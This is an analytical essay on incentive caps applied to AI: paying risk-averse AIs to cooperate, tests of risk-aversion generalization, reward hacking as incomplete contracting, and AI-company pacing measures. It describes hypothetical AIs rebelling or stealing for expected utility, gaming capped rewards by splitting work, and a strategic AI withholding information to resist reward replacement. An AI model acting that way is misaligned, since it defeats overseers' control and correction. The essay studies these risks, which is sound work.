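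Too much risk aversion causes a different kind of bad behavior. Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI that could also steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. The table gives the expected utility of each option for three levels of risk aversion.

| α | Rebel (50% chance of the universe) | Cooperate (51% chance of $394) | Steal (99% chance of $10) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | Rebel |
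| 0.01 | 0.5000 | 0.5001 | 0.09 | Cooperate |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.63 | Steal |

People could still win over the first AI by offering it about $3.94 million, which they may be able to afford if the system is very capable. Offering the third AI more money wouldn't help, because $394 already gives it nearly all the utility that money can. People would instead have to make payment more certain or theft less likely to succeed.

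Thornley and MacAskill would also pay AIs in real money instead of points that only the developer controls, because an AI could come to care about points only up to some limit and still want unlimited paperclips, which would leave it with a motive to rebel. Limiting only its desire for points would be like capping only one part of a banker's pay. Money and computing power help with almost any goal, so an AI that is consistently risk-averse about them must also limit how much it values whatever it would use them for.

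A risk-averse AI might still refuse instructions that make a catastrophe more likely. By Thornley and MacAskill's reasoning, paying the AI reduces this problem, because it could use the money to soften a catastrophe, which it values almost as much as preventing one. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1%, an instruction would raise it to 8%, and the AI has a 90% chance of being able to use its payment in a catastrophe. If it obeys, the risk of a catastrophe it can't soften is 10% of 8%, or 0.8%. That is below the original 1%, so it obeys. It would refuse an instruction that raised the risk to 11%, because the same calculation gives 1.1%. They therefore advise against combining such risk aversion with a goal of maximizing welfare without constraints, since the AI might do something drastic to prevent even a tiny chance of disaster.

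An employee who has reached a bonus ceiling may slow down because work is tiring. Thornley and MacAskill argue that an AI needn't slow down as it gets richer. The curve above describes only how the AI chooses between gambles, and developers could train it to work equally hard at any level of wealth.

### Tests on language models

Nobody can safely train an AI on real chances to take over the world, so the hope for risk-averse AIs depends on whether risk aversion learned from small gambles carries over to very large ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on low-stakes choices and then tested it on imaginary choices with astronomically high stakes.

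| Training at low stakes | Chose the safe, cooperative option at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Adding a risk-averse direction to the model's activations, without retraining | 39% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Learning from worked examples | 70% |

The stakes in training and testing differed by up to 98 orders of magnitude, so a rise from 2% to 70% is impressive. But a model that picks another option 30% of the time is no safeguard against rebellion, and Zhang and colleagues say the method isn't yet reliable enough.

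Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach risk aversion as part of a model's character. They wrote short first-person descriptions, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They gave one copy of the model the description in its instructions and trained another copy to respond the same way without it. The training used open-ended situations, not the multiple-choice gambles used in the test.

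In the best results from character training, two Qwen models still made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time when Dhoot and colleagues changed the form of the test, for example by hiding the choice inside a larger piece of work. Models trained directly on gambles did so 46–57% of the time. On two Gemma models, direct training did as well as character training or better. After character training, the larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. In Thornley and MacAskill's example, this error leads to small, safe thefts.

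As a side effect, character training made all four models more inclined to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. This matters for deals that involve a long wait, such as Thornley and MacAskill's suggestion to pay for safety research only once people can judge its quality. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a five-year delay raises the necessary payment from $394 to about $633. At 50% a year, it would be about $3,000. That is still cheap, so impatience alone wouldn't ruin the plan, but the side effect shows that training one attitude can shift another. The models' interest in power changed only modestly and their interest in wealth hardly at all. All these tests used hypothetical choices, and a model may act differently when it expects a real payment.

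A more basic test is whether a language model can follow a plainly stated bounded goal. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which had to keep a number near a target for 100 steps. At each step the model chose how much to add, and the number also changed by a random amount between −5 and +3. The model earned a point for each unit it added and lost points when the number was more than 10 away from the target. At 11 above the target, it lost 110 points per step, so overshooting was never worthwhile.

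The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then drifted. Some kept adding far past the target. In a version with two numbers to control, they tended to increase one and neglect the other, even though the feedback listed the points for each separately. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that these failures looked like runaway optimization rather than random confusion.

The paper's observations also support a simpler explanation, that the models copied their earlier answers. The models saw the full history of their actions at every step, and many fell into repetitive patterns. In a related task, harvesting a renewable resource, GPT-4o mini let the stock grow to its maximum and then took too little, the opposite of what a model seeking ever more would do. Running the same tasks without the history would help separate the two explanations. Each model had only ten runs per task, and much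 stronger models are now available, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. They do show that a model can describe a limit correctly, respect it for a while and then go past it even when it gains nothing by doing so.

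## How far does the comparison between pay rules and AI training hold?

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) treats a reward function as an incomplete contract. A complete contract would state what the agent earns for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people fail to foresee some circumstances, find others too expensive to describe, and leave out whatever a court couldn't verify. Designers of rewards leave gaps for similar reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to race, but the program circled the targets that gave points and never finished the course.

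If rewards are incomplete contracts, careful drafting won't close every gap. Evidence from training supports this, although a new exploit replaces a blocked one only if the model is likely enough to come across it.

The comparison also implies that Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for weak incentives applies to AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car, which a developer can easily reward for speed but not for letting other drivers in. A weaker reward for speed may therefore leave more room for courtesy. This argument only partly carries over to training, because it assumes the agent has some other motive to be courteous. The closest equivalent in a model is its earlier behavior, which a KL penalty helps preserve. Under GRPO, cutting every reward by the same factor has no effect, as the example with four answers showed.

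People also fill gaps in their contracts with unwritten terms. Someone who earns a fee for each box carried across a room will walk around a vase that is in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because they expect to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed if they break it. A robot that earns reward only for boxes will knock the vase over. A rule against breaking vases isn't enough, because breaking one may be justified if the boxes hold medical equipment that someone needs urgently. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need AI systems that can consult human norms outside their reward.

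That contrast has weakened since 2018, because language models have learned a lot about unwritten terms from human text. This may be why telling a model in the training prompt that it was allowed to cheat prevented the wider misbehavior that Anthropic had seen. But a model faces no penalty for breaking a vase unless the developer builds one into training, and rewarding it for breaking vases can weaken the norm it learned.

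### Who responds to a cap

When a government caps bonuses, banks have to obey, but the bankers who lose money can leave. Banks therefore look for lawful ways to make up the loss, which is why UK banks moved pay from bonuses into fixed allowances. In AI training, the developer both writes and applies the cap, and usually wants it to work. The model can't leave, and nobody is trying to restore its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that designers don't bargain with machines over rewards.

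The leakage rates found at banks are therefore a poor guide to capped rewards in AI training. They mostly measure how far employers rewrote contracts, whereas in training only the model's behavior changes in response to the cap. An exception occurs when the development team's own success depends on the score. If a cap lowers a benchmark result just before a product launch, the team has a reason to raise it, which would also let the model earn more reward.

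Training is also easier to study than a labor market. Lyu and colleagues could rerun training with one exploit blocked and see what the model did instead. Economists couldn't rerun 2014 without the EU bonus cap, so they had to compare banks that differed in many other ways. But repeating a training run is affordable mainly for small models. Inspection also becomes less useful if a model learns to hide its cheating.

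A salesperson who expects to hit a pay cap can plan a way around it before trying anything. Basic reinforcement learning only makes answers that scored well more likely, so an exploit has to occur at least once before training can reinforce it. If a model produces an exploit once in a million answers, a run of 100,000 answers has about a 10% chance of containing it, while a run of 10 million almost certainly will. Similarly, the threat of dismissal can deter someone who has never broken a rule, but a penalty in training has no effect until an answer incurs it.

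A capable model narrows this gap, because it can reason about how the developer will score it and may think of an exploit it has never tried. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call an AI "weakly strategic" if it simply does well on a reward that differs from what people want. A "strongly strategic" AI could manipulate people or change its own reward. If it expected its designers to replace its reward, it might withhold information to prevent that. The designers might then have to offer it something to accept the change, as an employer pays an employee to accept a new contract, and the old reward would affect how much they had to offer. Unlike models in ordinary training, such an AI would have some of the bargaining power that bankers have.

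### Why employees are a closer match than banks

A model is more like an individual employee on a pay plan they can't change, such as the contact-lens and pharmaceutical salespeople, than like a bank. The salespeople's employers designed the plans, wanted them to work and replaced them when they worked badly. The salespeople could respond only by changing how they did their jobs. A model can also respond only through how it does its task, but it doesn't get tired, so it has less reason to stop working when it reaches a ceiling and more reason to do something else.

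The comparison suggests that developers can check whether a reward cap leads a model to split up its work. Suppose a developer caps a coding agent's reward at 3 points per step. A repair worth 6 points earns 3 if the agent makes it in one step, and 6 if it splits the repair into two equal steps. Training would favor splitting the work, much as managers who had reached a bonus ceiling moved profit into another year. A cap on the reward for the whole task would remove this incentive.

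The best objection to the comparison is that pay acts on people who already have goals, whereas training changes the agent itself. When the contact-lens company dropped its ceiling, the same people changed how they worked in response to the new plan. A model that has learned an exploit may keep using it after the reward is removed. Animal breeding might therefore be a better comparison than employment. A breeder who selects hens for the number of eggs they lay produces later generations that lay more, without giving any hen a reason to do so.

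The objection is right that studies of salespeople can't be used to predict what a model will do after training. The sizes of the effects they found also depend on fatigue and family budgets, which models don't have. But during training, a cap redirects a model's behavior as it does an employee's. Extra work on the capped task brings no further reward, so behavior shifts towards whatever is still rewarded and within reach. The evidence from employees is therefore useful for predicting the direction of a shift, but the developer has to measure its size.

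### OpenAI's cap on investor returns

The comparison with banks fits an AI company better than it fits a model. The company's investors can put their money elsewhere, and its staff and customers can go to a rival. If a limit leaves them worse off, the company has a reason to make up for it or drop the limit.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and set up a "capped-profit" company in March 2019, saying it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit.

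OpenAI loosened the limit before removing it. In 2023 *The Economist* reported that the limit would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. According to news reports, investors in the October 2024 funding round could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

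In May 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company would replace its capped structure with ordinary stock. He wrote that the cap had made sense when one AI developer seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did now that there were many strong ones. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The nonprofit kept control and received about 26% of the shares, plus a right to more if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

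Suppose investors had put in $10 billion with a limit of ten times their money, and ignore the nonprofit's right to extra shares.

| Total to share out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

In this example, removing the cap helps the nonprofit if the company does moderately well, but costs it most of the money if the company does extremely well, which is the case the cap was for.

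OpenAI's history is better evidence on whether a company can keep a profit cap that its rivals don't have than on whether a cap restrains risk. It is a poor test of restraint because investors who can earn up to 100 times their investment still have almost every reason to want growth. Investors who could put their money elsewhere made much of their funding conditional on a new structure, and the company agreed. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a firm that cuts bonuses when its rivals don't faces the same problem. OpenAI may also have wanted a simpler structure for its own reasons. The EU bonus cap lasted longer partly because banks couldn't repeal it.

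### Anthropic's training delay

Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The delay isn't strictly an incentive cap, because it restricts an activity rather than the gain from it, but it raises the same question of whether effort falls or moves elsewhere.

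Amodei's main reasons for delaying pretraining were to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard than it had reached, though no incident had prompted the delay. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called more generally for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment and related work, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

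The delay seems to postpone dangerous capabilities only slightly. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimates a median effect of 2 to 3 days, though Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay.

The model simulates a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of it. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a variant of the model, describes two of its main assumptions. Computing power grows by about 180% a year, whatever happens to research. AI systems' "research taste", their judgment about which experiments are worth running, improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. With these assumptions, the loop runs fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026),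 all the forecasters expected AI systems to take over AI research in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress.

Pausing one pretraining run does not affect most of this loop. Researchers can keep experimenting with existing models, new chips keep arriving, and the run that starts in January can use whatever researchers learn in the meantime. The 2.5-day estimate would follow if the postponed run accounted for about 6% of the progress otherwise expected in those six weeks, since 6% of 42 days is about 2.5 days.

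Taken at face value, effort that continues elsewhere makes up for 39 or 40 of the 42 days. Much of this research would have gone on without the delay, so it would be wrong to call this a leakage rate of 0.95. The figure of 2 to 3 days doesn't separate that research from any effort that the delay relocated. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would use the free computing power for their later training, which would be real relocation. Moving staff to alignment works in the opposite direction, because it shifts effort to the neglected task, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would recommend.

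### Limits that cover more of the loop

Forecasts for other limits suggest that coverage matters more than length.

| Limit | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait of the same kind | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
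| At most 15% of computing power for capabilities research | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", when AI research speeds itself up |

The first three rows come from Lifland, and the last comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. A wait delays progress by more than its own length because it applies to every new model, so each generation contributes later to the next. The delay would be even longer if researchers had to stop work during the wait. Gould and Bostock point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) that researchers can continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

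The 15% limit is the broadest. In one illustration by Larsen and Dean, a company starts with 64% of its computing power in capabilities research, so the limit would cut that by about three-quarters. A limit on pretraining results alone would be easier to get around. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, reply that a developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text worse, and so look weaker than it was. The limit would also miss advances made after pretraining, as Pachocki had acknowledged.

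These forecasts aren't independent evidence. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Larsen and Dean belong to the same group as Lifland. The model's dates are also sensitive to its assumptions. In ronbodkin's version, AI systems improve more slowly at judging whether a result will hold up in real use, and that change alone moves the automation of nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. The ranking of the limits is easier to believe than the number of days, because it follows from how much of the research each limit affects.

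The delay could still succeed on Anthropic's terms, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule, if the company uses the six weeks to secure its weights before a more dangerous model exists. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is describing the delay to one company's next model, while Lifland is estimating the effect on dangerous capabilities, so both can be right.

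### Slowing down alone

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warns that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A common bonus cap solves this problem in Bénabou and Tirole's model. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a shared slowdown.

Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practice. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety measure, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the measure. Bankers don't choose a bank because it caps their bonuses, so the comparison with pay may be too pessimistic here. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which leads others to race. In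 *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that the company calling for restraint is in the lead.

A law could bind all American companies, but not their competitors abroad. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so he wants the US to pause research as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China.
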